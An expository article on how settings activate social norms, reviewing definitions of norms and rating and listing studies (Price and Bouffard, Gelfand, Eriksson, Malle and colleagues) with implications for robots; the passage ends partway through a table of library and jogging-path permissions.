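# How Quickly and Consistently People Recall the Norms of a Setting, and What This Means for Robots

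## What it means for a setting to activate a norm

Norm activation is the process by which the cues of a place or occasion make a rule of conduct available in a person's mind. Psychologists study it to learn how people find the few rules that matter now among the very many they know. Roboticists are interested because a machine that works among people needs some way to do the same. For example, when a woman's phone rings in a library, she fumbles to silence it, whispers "hold on" and walks out to take the call in an ordinary voice. Nobody tells her to do this, and she wouldn't do it in her own kitchen.

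The example comes from *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), a news release from DARPA, the American military research agency, about a project it funded at Brown and Tufts universities. In the release, programme manager Reza Ghanadan said that people seem to hold an enormous number of norms, that these are highly specific to context, and that only a relevant subset becomes active in any one situation. The release adds that activation is extremely quick. Ghanadan's evidence for the speed was that people detect violations very quickly, but this doesn't show that the norm was active before the violation. A reader who looks up at once when somebody talks loudly may have had the rule in mind all along, or the loud talker may have reminded him of it. Much of the research since then has aimed to distinguish these possibilities.

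### What counts as a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a particular context, provided that enough members of a community both follow the instruction ("prevalence") and demand that one another follow it ("normative demand"). According to *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2017), "enough" typically means a majority, though the threshold may vary with the norm and the community.

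Norms differ from other common behaviors in that they carry a normative demand, meaning that people expect each other to follow them. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm because customers expect it of everyone who orders. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, since the people who do it don't require it of anyone else. Collective habits such as walking upright aren't norms either, because human anatomy is enough to explain why nearly everyone does it.

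Observers can find it hard to tell whether people are following a norm or just doing something common. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot beach with a long queue at the ice-cream stand and sunbathers everywhere eating ice cream, and they point to several clues that only the queuing is a matter of norms. People queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways. They wait in line even though everybody would rather order on arrival. And bystanders chide anyone who cuts in. Such punishment is evidence of a norm but not part of the definition, so queuing would still be a norm if everyone always kept to the line and nobody ever had to complain.

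Values such as fairness or dignity apply to many kinds of action in many contexts, whereas a norm ties one action to one context. Consideration for others is a value, for example, and whispering in the reading room is a norm. The line between social and moral norms is much less clear. According to *Norms: Inference and Interventions* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, the two are hard to tell apart without committing to a particular theory. Here, the same definition can cover both the rule about whispering and the rule against stealing the books.

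The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms differently. According to a review of her *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow conditionally. The preference depends on empirical expectations, about what others do, and normative expectations, about what others think one ought to do. Her account and Malle's will classify most everyday cases the same way. The role of belief is clearest when someone is mistaken. Suppose a new student believes that everyone stands when the professor enters, but nobody stands or expects it. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil call this an illusory norm. Under the 2019 definition, no norm exists in this case, but the student falsely believes that one does and will still stand up.

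In the experiments, participants report which norms they think apply in a setting. If nine people in ten answer "be quiet" for a library, that is good evidence of a shared belief, but it doesn't show how many of them are quiet in libraries. Malle and colleagues blur this distinction. They define prevalence as the extent to which people follow a norm, then use the word for the share of participants who stated a norm when shown a scene.

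### Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in three types. A prescription concerns what one is supposed to do (return the book), a prohibition what one must not do (shout), and a permission what one may do (use an empty desk). Prescriptions and prohibitions also vary in strength. Malle's four studies in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* found that people consistently rank English expressions of this strength, with "frowned upon" milder than "unacceptable", which is milder than "forbidden".

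Malle and colleagues suggest writing a norm as a relation 𝔻(A, C) between an action A and a context C, where 𝔻 ranges from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted, in the sense of optional) to 1 (prescribed). In ordinary speech, "permitted" also covers prescribed actions, such as returning a library book. People asked what they may do in a library will therefore name some prescribed actions along with the optional ones. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of overlap in its data.

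The same paper gives a reason to expect prescriptions and prohibitions to come to mind differently. A person who enters a room needs something to do, so it would be useful for the room to bring its prescriptions to mind immediately. Prohibitions are useful only to someone who is considering the wrong act, and the list of prohibited acts in any place is practically endless. Beaches that forbid nudity need an explicit rule because some other beaches permit it, but no beach needs a rule against murder, because none permits it. On this view, thinking of an act activates the prohibition against it, and a setting by itself activates few prohibitions. This reasoning assumes that minds work efficiently, which is not always true. Malle and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that settings might call up prohibitions most readily, because people tend to react more strongly to bad things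 than to good ones.

### Setting and context

A setting is a place or occasion that people recognise as being of a certain kind, such as a library or a board meeting. It is only part of the context, which is everything a norm depends on. Malle and colleagues list the space, the time of day, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role, without claiming that the list is complete. Norms can therefore vary within the same library. A librarian at the enquiry desk is supposed to talk to visitors, guests at an evening book launch chat over wine, and someone who sees a reader collapse between the shelves should shout.

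A photograph of a library shows the setting but leaves the viewer to imagine the rest of the context. In the scene experiments, researchers partly addressed this by giving participants a role before each picture, since a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant have different duties. Nobody has a good general account of what makes two contexts the same, and Malle and colleagues count this among the hardest problems in cognitive science. Eight places as different as a cave and a boardroom will probably share fewer norms than eight restaurants, so a measurement of how much norms differ between settings depends in part on which places the experimenter picked.

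How a context activates its norms is also an open question. In one model, a person notices enough features to conclude that she is in a library, and that conclusion activates the whole set of library norms. In the other, individual features activate norms directly, without her needing to conclude where she is. The bookshelves activate the norm of keeping quiet, a stranger's phone on the desk activates the norm of leaving it alone, and she ends up with the right set because such features usually occur together. Malle and colleagues described both models in 2019 without choosing between them. The models should lead to different results in unusual settings, such as a pub with old books lining the walls. If shelves directly activate the norm of keeping quiet, drinkers there should feel a slight inclination to lower their voices.

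### Knowing a norm, having it active, obeying it

Malle and his co-authors distinguish a norm, a person's representation of it, and compliance with it. The norm is a fact about a community. A person represents the norm if she knows that people follow it and demand it. To comply, she must also try to follow it *because* people follow it and demand it. For example, a man who whispers in a library because he has lost his voice is not complying with a norm.

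Activating a norm is a step between knowing it and complying with it. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes in detail a model proposed by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that has a separate component for each step. In their model, one part of the mind stores the norms a person has learned. Another detects cues that some of those norms apply now, and to whom. A third generates the motivation to comply and to punish people who do not. Activation, as the term is used here, belongs to the second component.

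Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The phone's owner might know that people should be quiet in libraries, but be deep in a novel and answer at full volume before she remembers where she is. She knew the norm, but it was not active. Or she might see that her child's school is calling, feel that she ought to go outside, and take the call at her desk anyway, breaking a norm that was active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a diner feels pressure to follow the rule of leaving a 20 per cent tip but keeps the money. Or she might walk out to the lobby simply because the signal is better there, in which case her behaviour conforms to the norm but the norm played no part in it.

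The last possibility is awkward for researchers because it means that good behaviour in a setting does not show that a norm is active. Some theorists go much further. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews have suggested that certain norms exist in no individual mind and are simply the product of recurring patterns of interaction. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Celia Heyes defines normativity by what people do (comply, enforce and comment) and objects to the usual focus on rules and on inherited mechanisms for processing them. If views like these hold for some norms, there may be nothing in the head to activate in those cases. Evidence that people can quickly state a norm counts against this strong claim, at least for that norm, but leaves open whether the rule influenced their behaviour before anyone asked about it.

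### Three claims that can come apart

To say that a library activates its norms is to make claims about speed (people recall the norms quickly), agreement (they recall the same ones) and specificity (the norms differ from those of other settings). Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. People would recall the rule against hitting strangers quickly and with near-total agreement, but the rule is the same in a library, on a beach and in a boardroom. The procedures of a particular laboratory are highly specific, but a new technician may need a minute to recall them. Two dinner guests may each know at once what to do with a napkin on leaving the table, but do different things.

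Calling recall "quick" means little without a comparison, because one second is slow for recognising a word but fast for reading a sentence. The useful comparison is between norms that belong to the setting shown and norms that belong to another setting. If people who see a library take as long to accept its norms as they do to accept a restaurant's, seeing the library has given them no head start, and they are probably looking up each norm as it is presented. That result would count against the claim that people recall a setting's norms quickly, even if all the answers were fairly fast.

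If forty people looked at the same picture and wrote forty different lists, there would be little sign of agreement. Less extreme results take more judgement. If a third of them write "be quiet", that falls short of the definition, which requires something like a majority, but the others may hold the norm and not have thought to write it down. Agreement can also be high for the wrong reason. People might all write "read" because they like reading in libraries, or because libraries make them think of books. Their answers are evidence about norms only if the researcher has checked that people answer differently when asked about wishes and associations. Agreement among participants from one country shows only that their community agrees, which is all the definition requires.

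The plainest evidence against specificity would be the same few norms appearing on the lists for every scene. Subtler evidence could come from showing people a norm named only for the beach with a picture of a library and asking whether it applies there too. "Clean up after yourself" might be listed for only one scene and still apply nearly everywhere. Malle and colleagues concede that a norm missing from their own list for a scene, because people never volunteered it, may still apply there, perhaps more weakly.

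### Recall, recognition and what a reaction time can show

These two ways of testing specificity, collecting lists and offering candidates, correspond to the old distinction in memory research between recall and recognition. Recall means producing an answer, such as naming last year's dinner guests, and recognition means judging an answer that someone else supplies, such as picking those guests out of a set of photographs. People usually do better at recognition. Norms add another reason for this, since some are so obvious that people rarely think to mention them, and few people asked about a library would write "wear clothes".

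Recall tests tend to understate what people know, and their scores also depend on typing speed, vocabulary and patience. Their major advantage is that the experimenter suggests no answers, so a norm that many participants list independently is likely to be prominent in their minds. Recognition tests tend to overstate what people know. A suggested norm may sound reasonable to someone who had never thought of it, and a participant who says yes to everything will get every true item right. To detect this, experimenters have to include actions that don't belong to the scene and check whether participants reject them.

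Experimenters cannot directly detect a norm becoming available in the mind. They can time the interval between showing an action and receiving a key press, which includes reading the words, retrieving or checking the norm, deciding, and moving a finger. A single response time therefore reveals almost nothing about activation, but the difference between two can be informative if the tasks differ only in the respect being studied. For example, a picture of a library might stay on the screen while the phrase "being quiet" appears below it, and the participant judges whether one is supposed to do this there. If the picture has already activated the norm, the participant only has to match the phrase to it, and should say yes sooner than to an equally acceptable action from another scene, which still requires thought.

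The inference goes wrong if the two actions differ in some other way. For example, shorter and more common phrases take less time to read. Participants can also answer faster by being less careful, so their errors need to be counted as well as their response times. Plain association is harder to rule out. The word "books" is easier to process beside a picture of a library whether or not any rule is involved, and associations are a poor guide to norms. As Malle and colleagues remark, tables and chairs are closely linked in memory, yet people are expected to eat at tables and sit on chairs. Unlike the woman with the ringing phone, every participant in such a task has also just read the words "supposed to", which may be enough to start a search for norms that the picture alone would never have prompted.

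## Rating studies: how appropriate a behaviour is in each situation

Psychologists compared the norms of different settings long before anyone timed people's answers about them. They named a place and an act, such as a church and reading, and asked people to rate how appropriate the act was there. With enough of these appropriateness ratings, researchers can test how much people agree and how specific the norms are to each setting, but not how quickly people recall them, because participants answer in their own time.

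### Fifteen behaviours in fifteen situations

The method comes from Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*. They had 52 undergraduates each rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The behaviours were running, talking, kissing, writing, eating, sleeping, mumbling, reading, fighting, belching, arguing, jumping, crying, laughing and shouting, which they picked from detailed diaries that a group of students kept for a day. The situations also came from students' reports of their day, and included places, such as a bus, an elevator or a park, and occasions, such as a date, a job interview or a family dinner.

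Ratings in such a table can vary for several reasons. In every situation, people may approve of eating more than of shouting. They may approve of more behaviours in a park than in a church. Or their view of a behaviour may depend on the situation, so that they rate reading above talking in one place and below it in another, which statisticians call an interaction. Price and Bouffard found that behaviours, situations and the interaction between them each accounted for a substantial proportion of the total variance. Differences between the students mattered less, according to *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023), which repeated the study with a new sample half a century later.

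Price and Bouffard proposed a concept for each of the two simpler kinds of difference. Behavioural appropriateness is how fitting people find a behaviour across situations. Situational constraint is how much a situation restricts behaviour in general. In a second study, they measured both in other ways with 42 new participants and reported initial evidence that the concepts reflect real features of behaviours and situations, not just the format of one questionnaire. The two studies, with 52 and 42 participants, were large enough to show that situations matter but too small to settle how appropriate any one behaviour is in any one situation.

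### What the interaction adds

A small example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The ratings below are invented, on the same scale from 0 to 9.

| Invented ratings | Library | Party | Park | Average for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Talk | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Shout | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average for the situation | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The average of a row is the appropriateness of the behaviour, which is 7 for both reading and talking and 4 for shouting. The average of a column shows the constraint of the situation, and a lower average means higher constraint. The library, at 4, is the strictest of the three places, and the park, at 8, is the most lenient.

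Someone who knew only these averages would naturally guess each rating by adding the behaviour's average to the situation's average and subtracting the overall average of 6. For both reading and talking in the library, this gives 7 + 4 − 6 = 5, but the actual ratings are 9 for reading and 3 for talking. The guesses are right for every behaviour in the park and wrong for every behaviour in the library and at the party. These errors are the interaction, which makes up 53 per cent of the variance in this example, against 27 per cent for situations and 20 per cent for behaviours.

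If the guesses had been right everywhere, the library would have no norms of its own. People would rank the three behaviours in the same order in all three places, and the only difference between a library and a party would be that everything was a little less acceptable in the library. A person could manage with one list of good and bad behaviour and a sense of how careful to be. Because of the interaction, she also needs to know which place she is in.

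Even a very low rating may owe little to the particular combination of behaviour and setting. Shouting in the library scores 0, six points below the overall average. Two of those points come from people's general dislike of shouting, two from libraries being strict about all behaviour, and only two from shouting in a library in particular.

Real ratings contain interactions too. Eriksson and colleagues recruited 555 Americans online in January 2023 and used Price and Bouffard's 15 situations with a longer list of 37 behaviours. Each participant rated ten of the behaviours in five situations. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) later reused the ratings in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* and printed some of the individual averages. Reading scored 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. Drinking water averaged 7.70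 across all situations and writing 4.91, but at a job interview they scored 5.39 and 4.94, so the gap shrank from almost three points to less than half a point. These combinations are not a fair sample, because Strimling and colleagues listed them for being ones a language model had misjudged badly, and a model that relied on general averages would do worst where the interaction was large.

Eriksson and colleagues write that a situation's effect on ratings stays fairly constant across behaviours, citing Price and Bouffard. That is hard to reconcile with Price and Bouffard's own result, in which the interaction between behaviour and situation was one of the substantial sources of variance. Eriksson and colleagues did find that a behaviour's average rating hardly depends on which situations are included. When they split the 15 situations at random into groups of seven and eight, the behaviours'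 averages in the two groups correlated at between 0.83 and 0.92. But averaging over seven situations cancels most of what is peculiar to any one of them, so the correlation would be high even if the interaction were large. The finding therefore establishes only that some behaviours are rated more appropriate than others in general, which is already clear from the ratings for fighting (0.71) and laughing (6.82).

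Researchers compute situational constraint as an average of the ratings, which is also a crude measure of it. A situation constrains people if it narrows the range of things they may do, and situations with the same average can differ in that range. If three behaviours score 5, 5 and 5 in one situation and 9, 6 and 0 in another, both situations average 5. But people seem to have no firm view about any behaviour in the first, while in the second they clearly approve of one behaviour and reject another.

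Highly restrictive settings may be uncommon. In *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived Through Patterns of Joint Action?*, participants watched animations of settings and rated how appropriate various activities would be in them. After an animation of a basketball game, average ratings on a seven-point scale ranged from 1.70 for reading a book to 6.18 for the highest-rated activity, with several activities in between. The researchers remark that most settings leave people a good deal of freedom. The exceptions they name are settings with narrow goals, fixed procedures and a watchful leader, and settings with agreed rules, such as games.

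### Grouping situations by their ratings

*The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (Price, 1974) used people's ratings of the same behaviours in many situations to find which situations were similar. It correlated the ratings of each pair of situations across behaviours, so two situations counted as similar if the behaviours that suited one also suited the other. A cluster analysis, which groups similar items, then produced four clusters of situations. Grouping behaviours by the situations they suited also produced four clusters. Certain clusters of behaviours were uniquely appropriate in certain clusters of situations.

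This suggests that settings fall into groups with similar norms. Someone who has learned how to behave in a few settings from a group could make a reasonable guess about another she has never visited. Such groups could also help a robot that has to store norms by setting, since it could store less. The method groups settings by what people do in them, not by how they look, so a chapel might well belong with a concert hall but not with a village hall, even if the chapel and village hall are nearly identical buildings.

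The clusters do not reflect constraint, because a correlation ignores the general level of the scores. In the invented table, the library correlates with the park at 0.76 and with the party at −0.65. The analysis would therefore group the library with the park, the most lenient of the three places, because reading scores relatively high and shouting relatively low in both. A visitor who relied on this grouping would wrongly expect chatting to be as acceptable in the library as in the park.

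The number of families, four, also depends on the list of behaviours. Fifteen broad acts such as jumping, belching and talking can separate quiet occasions from lively ones, but they might not separate a lecture from a funeral. People sit still and keep quiet at both, but for different reasons and with different duties. A finer list would probably produce more families.

Pervin (1978), in *Definitions, Measurements, and Classifications of Stimuli, Situations, and Environments*, raised a more basic objection. Price and Bouffard never defined a situation, he pointed out, and their situations seem to have little to define them apart from the ratings. If so, it is no discovery that the situations in one cluster call for similar behaviour, since similar ratings are what put them there. To predict anything, one needs some way to recognise a member of the cluster before asking anyone how to behave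 in it, such as its furniture, its purpose or the people present. (Pervin contrasted the study of animal signals, in which a biologist can describe the signal without mentioning the response.)

Pervin proposed defining a situation by who is involved, where they are and what they are doing, so that a change in any of these produces a new situation. By that standard, many of Price and Bouffard's items are only parts of situations. "On a date" and "at the movies" can describe the same evening, and the appropriateness of kissing at the movies, which averaged 4.57 in 2023, presumably depends on whether it is a date. In *Defining Basic Domains of Situation Variables*, Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) asked 77 university students what changes the way their own traits show. They sorted the more than 7,000 reports into at least four broad domains, and location was only one of them. A table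 whose columns are mostly places therefore covers the setting well but leaves out much of the rest of the context.

### From 33 nations to 90 societies

Ratings from Americans cannot show whether people elsewhere would agree. *Differences between tight and loose cultures* (2011), by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, applied the method in 33 nations. It calls a culture tight if its norms are strong and people tolerate little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak and people tolerate more. Gelfand and colleagues treated low average ratings across everyday situations as one sign of a tight culture, which let them compare countries using situational constraint, the measure Price and Bouffard had used to compare a church with a park. Between 2000 and 2003, they collected ratings from 111 to 312 people in each society, all of whom rated every combination of behaviour and situation.

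Two decades later, Eriksson, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger survey, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, they gathered answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies. They took 12 behaviours from Gelfand's study, added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone, and paired each behaviour with ten of Gelfand's situations: a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party. They call the resulting 150 combinations everyday norms, and each person rated a random portion of them on a six-point scale.

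People in different societies largely agreed on what was most appropriate, and the researchers conclude that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. On this evidence, someone who moves abroad should usually expect the same norm about eating on a bus as at home. This is good support for specificity, because it means that the differences in norms between a library and a party are not peculiar to one country.

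The choice of behaviours probably made the societies look more alike than they are. The researchers used acts that people everywhere perform, such as talking, eating and laughing, and asked their local collaborators to report any behaviour or situation that would make no sense in their society. The list left out customs that a traveller would expect to get wrong, such as how to greet an elder or when to take off one's shoes.

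The differences that did appear were related to what the researchers call individualistic morality, which they measured with nine dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 (Ethiopia) to 1.3 (Sweden), and societies with higher scores gave more permissive ratings overall. The scores accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in societies' overall ratings. The researchers estimate that a society one unit higher rates behaviour 0.28 points more appropriate, so the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to about 0.9 points on a scale that spans five. Societies with high scores were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour but stricter than others about behaviour that inconveniences people.

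These society averages are less precise than the size of the survey suggests. The samples were not representative, and about 70 per cent of the people who stated their status were students. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) reanalysed the data and found that each combination had a median of 54 ratings per society, with as few as one in some cases. About a fifth of the variance between societies was noise from the sampling of respondents. The high share of students seems to matter less, because students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample in the 54 societies with enough students to check. This check does not show whether the non-students who answered resemble those who never saw the survey.

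### Why the setting changes the rating

For each combination, the 2025 researchers also asked some participants what someone who disapproved of the behaviour would see as its main problem. Participants could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that there was some other problem, or that nobody would disapprove. Kissing in a job interview struck people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies as lacking sense.

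The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each complaint depended on something other than the behaviour itself. It was 9 per cent for vulgarity, 60 per cent for inconsiderateness and 79 per cent for lack of sense. Cursing, for example, is about equally vulgar anywhere, whereas laughter bothers people only where they want quiet. Together, inconsiderateness and lack of sense had a correlation of −0.95 with the setting-specific part of the ratings.

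Some of that correlation comes from the form of the question. People who find a behaviour entirely acceptable will tend to answer that nobody would disapprove, so combinations with high ratings get fewer complaints. The difference between the types of complaint is more informative, because the question doesn't require complaints of vulgarity to depend on the behaviour and complaints of lack of sense to depend on the situation.

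The complaints also raise doubt about whether every low rating reflects a norm, since a norm exists only if people demand that others follow it. People demand quiet in a library, but a cinema audience would probably not insist that nobody open a newspaper before the lights go down. Raters mark that behaviour down because it is odd. The 2025 researchers found that people rated a behaviour as more appropriate the more common they thought it was, with a correlation of 0.84. Norms make behaviour common, but people also infer that something must be wrong with a rare act, and the ratings do not separate these two effects.

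### Changes over twenty and fifty years

The 2025 survey reused Gelfand's behaviours and situations, so the researchers could compare the two sets of ratings, which were very similar. Most of the change was in particular behaviours, and it was mostly in the same direction across societies. In the main comparison of 22 societies, crying became more acceptable in all of them, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in 21, by 0.48 points. Average ratings fell by 0.34 points for flirting and 0.31 for arguing, and each became more acceptable in only a few societies.

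The survey's estimated overall shift is only 0.03 points, although its title describes everyday norms as having become more permissive. The shift also depends heavily on two behaviours, crying and headphone use. The average change for the other ten is slightly negative, at about −0.04. Headphone use is hard to compare over time because far fewer people wore headphones in public in 2000.

The American data cover a longer period but only 14 behaviours, since Eriksson and colleagues (2023) left out sleeping, reasoning that sleepers are not acting consciously. Most behaviours had become somewhat less appropriate since 1974, especially those that are loud, aggressive or take up space, with the largest falls for fighting and arguing. Arguing became less appropriate in both comparisons, but the general direction of change differed between them. The 1974 raters were students and the 2023 raters were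 a mixed group of adults, but this difference probably explains little of the fall, because older and younger people gave similar average ratings in 2023.

All of these changes are in ratings averaged over situations. The 2025 researchers also looked for change in the setting-specific part of the ratings. They found slightly more tolerance of behaviour that is inconsiderate in a particular place, but the estimate changed direction when they excluded participants who had failed an attention check. People's view of arguing has shifted a little over twenty years, but there is no reliable sign that the difference between arguing in a library and arguing at a party has changed.

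### Disagreement behind an average

Two groups can give a behaviour the same average rating while holding quite different views. If half the raters give it 9 and half give it 0, the average is 4.5, the same as if half give it 4 and half give it 5. The raters disagree in the first case and are indifferent in the second, so neither average reflects a shared norm.

In the American study, Eriksson and colleagues compared the average ratings given by men and women, by people above and below 40, by people with and without a college degree, and by liberals and conservatives. The correlations all lay between 0.97 and 0.99. These show that the groups largely agree on how appropriate behaviours are in general, for example that fighting is worse than talking. They do not show whether the groups agree about particular settings, because each group's ratings of the 37 behaviours were averaged over all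 15 situations. Each half of the sample also contributed several hundred ratings per behaviour, and averaging that many can smooth out a great deal of individual disagreement.

The spread of individual ratings gives a better idea of how much people agreed. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings for each combination of behaviour and situation and a median standard error of 0.32, which implies that a typical rater was about two points from the average on the ten-point scale. Raters agreed fairly well on some combinations and little on others. The largest standard error was 0.53, which implies a spread of roughly 3.3 points, more than the 2.9 or so expected if people answered at random. These figures are rough because the number of ratings differs between combinations, but they suggest that raters split into opposing groups on the most contested behaviours.

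Some splits may arise because raters imagine different scenes. Running at a football game averaged 4.55, as one would expect if some participants pictured a player and others a spectator. Raters could agree on the norms for each role and still produce a middling average with a wide spread. One cannot tell from the average alone whether they disagreed about the norm or pictured different scenes.

Both rating scales have an even number of steps, so each rater has to choose the appropriate or the inappropriate side. A researcher could easily count how many choose each side and compare this measure of community agreement with the majority that Malle and colleagues think a norm typically requires. The raw answers from both surveys are public, but the researchers who ran them used averages, which suit their questions about behaviours and societies.

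### Behaviours that somebody else chose

Every study of this kind starts with a list of behaviours, and the choice of behaviours can change the results considerably. In the invented table, the library looks much stricter than the party, with an average of 4 against 6, but without shouting both average 6. A list full of noisy acts will make any quiet place look restrictive, and a list of reading, writing and dozing would make a library look as free as a park. A measure of situational constraint therefore applies only to the behaviours on the list.

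Students' diaries record what people do in a day, but they omit much of what a setting requires because it does not seem worth writing down. Eriksson and colleagues narrowed the range of behaviours further. They chose everyday behaviours that people could in principle perform almost anywhere, which excludes procedures peculiar to one place, and they deliberately left out clearly obligatory behaviours. Their ratings can therefore show what people tolerate and condemn, but hardly anything of what they require. On the scale from prohibited to prescribed described earlier, rating studies cover the lower half well but little of the top. For example, a rating of 7.89 for reading in class does not show whether students are merely allowed to read or are supposed to.

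A confident rating also doesn't prove that the rater had a norm in mind beforehand. In the 2023 study, some participants had to rate doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. Hardly anyone can have learned a rule about this, but any rater can see that the pieces would be underfoot. Eriksson and colleagues give some reason to think that people often judge in this way. Their participants rated how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behaviour was, and these four qualities explained 62 per cent of the differences in the behaviours' overall appropriateness. Raters may have learned the norms from others and noticed the qualities separately. But they may also have worked out their answers on the spot from general ideas about noise and nuisance, which an untimed questionnaire gives them time to do.

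Rating studies don't show which behaviours people would think of on their own. A rater who sees "belch" beside "in church" has to think about belching, even if it would not have occurred to her there. Visitors to a library might think first of lowering their voices or putting books back where they found them, but the rating studies described here could not have shown this because neither behaviour was on their lists.

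## Listing studies: what people say one is supposed to do in a pictured scene

In a listing study, participants look at a picture of a place and write down what one is supposed to do there, so the behaviours come from them, not the researcher. The researcher measures agreement by counting how many people gave the same answer, and specificity by checking which answers recur for other places.

### Forerunners in the 1980s

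Psychologists first collected lists like these to learn how people categorise places. According to Malle and colleagues (2021), Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway asked participants in 1983 to list activities that were "appropriate" in various scenes, and the answers were systematic and well organised. Tversky and Hemenway wanted to build a taxonomy of scenes and identify its basic level, the level of generality at which people prefer to name and think about things. For furniture, the basic level is "chair", which is more informative than "furniture" and simpler than "kitchen chair". They found a similar level for scenes.

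Malle and colleagues believe the lists also revealed how people represent norms, because a person who can say what is appropriate on a beach must have something in mind that would guide her behavior there. But, as in the rating studies, "appropriate" covers what people may do as well as what they are supposed to do.

A year earlier, the psychologists Cantor, Mischel and Schwartz had studied occasions as well as places, using 36 kinds of situation that included parties, work and therapy sessions. Participants described the situations freely, rated them on structured scales and were timed as they formed mental images of them. People shared fairly orderly prototypes, or ideas of the typical case, and retrieved them easily. The prototypes often consisted of typical kinds of people doing typical things. This is early evidence that people agree about situations and recall them readily, but it concerns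 what people expect to happen, which can differ from what norms require. For example, someone's prototype of a party may well include a guest who drinks too much.

### Sixty seconds per picture

Malle and colleagues adapted the listing method to norms, in what they call the norm generation task. They started with 40 kinds of place typical of contemporary life, such as classrooms and elevators, and dropped the private ones because strangers are more likely to share norms about public places. From the rest they chose eight familiar and clearly different scenes, balancing work against recreation and human-made against natural surroundings. One set of four had a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom. The other had a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library.

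Each participant saw one set, in random order. Every trial began with a sentence that assigned a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this". Two seconds later the picture appeared, with a question below it. Each participant always read the same question, which was either "What are you supposed to do here?" (prescriptions), "What are you allowed to do here?" (permissions), or "What are you not allowed to do here?" (prohibitions). Participants had up to 60 seconds per picture to type as many answers as they could, pressing Enter after each one.

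The researchers recruited 121 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded two with duplicate IDs. They do not state where the remaining 119 lived. The paper's ethnic categories, such as African American and Latinx, suggest that most were in the United States, so the study probably shows agreement only within one national community. The three questions and two sets of scenes made six groups of about 20 people, so one person's answer changes the percentage for a single scene and question by about five points.

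People word the same norm in different ways, so two coders grouped answers with very similar meanings. "Be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk" became one norm. "Serve customers" and "deliver food" stayed separate because they could refer to different duties. The coders agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

People named an average of 6.11 norms per picture, with averages of 7.03 for permissions, 6.37 for prescriptions and 4.95 for prohibitions. The gap between prescriptions and prohibitions was about two thirds of a standard deviation, and it remained after the researchers allowed for the length of the answers. This difference fits their suggestion that a setting by itself brings few prohibitions to mind.

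Participants typed two thirds of their answers, about four norms each, in the first 30 seconds, and most stopped before the minute was up. These figures are compatible with fast recall but do not establish it, because reading and typing take up much of the time. The delay before the first answer would be more informative, but the researchers did not report it. Their evidence for speed comes from a separate experiment with yes/no judgments.

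### How many people gave the same answer

For each scene and question, the researchers ranked the norms by community agreement, the share of participants who named each norm, and kept the top ten. Average agreement over these ten was 37 per cent for prescriptions, 38 per cent for permissions and 27 per cent for prohibitions. Agreement fell steeply down the list, from about 75 per cent to 30 per cent within the five most popular prescriptions and permissions.

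Most of these norms were listed by fewer than half of participants, but recall tends to understate what people know. When the researchers showed other participants the most frequently listed actions and asked directly whether they were prescribed or allowed, nearly everyone said yes.

Malle and colleagues conclude that people agree less about prohibitions than about prescriptions, but this may be because people who listed prohibitions gave fewer answers, which alone would lower the share who named any particular one. If nobody named the same norm twice, adding up the share of participants who named each of the ten norms gives the number of them that an average participant listed. This comes to 3.7 for prescriptions, 3.8 for permissions and 2.7 for prohibitions, or 58, 54 and 55 per cent of the average participant's answers. So an answer about what is forbidden was nearly as likely to be one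 of the ten as an answer about what is prescribed.

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) lists the top seven permissions for two of the scenes, with the average position at which people typed each one, where 1 means first.

| Library | Named by | Average position | Jogging path | Named by | Average position |
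|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 84% | 2.1 | Walking | 87% | 1.4 |
| Studying | 68% | 1.8 | Running | 87% | 1.9 |
| Sitting | 47% | 3.1 | Jogging | 53% | 4.8 |
| Checking out books | 47% | 4.4 | Talking | 53% | 5.1 |
| Using computers | 32% | 5.3 | Listening to music | 33% | 4.3 |
| Learning | 32% | 6.0 | Biking | 27% | 4.7 |
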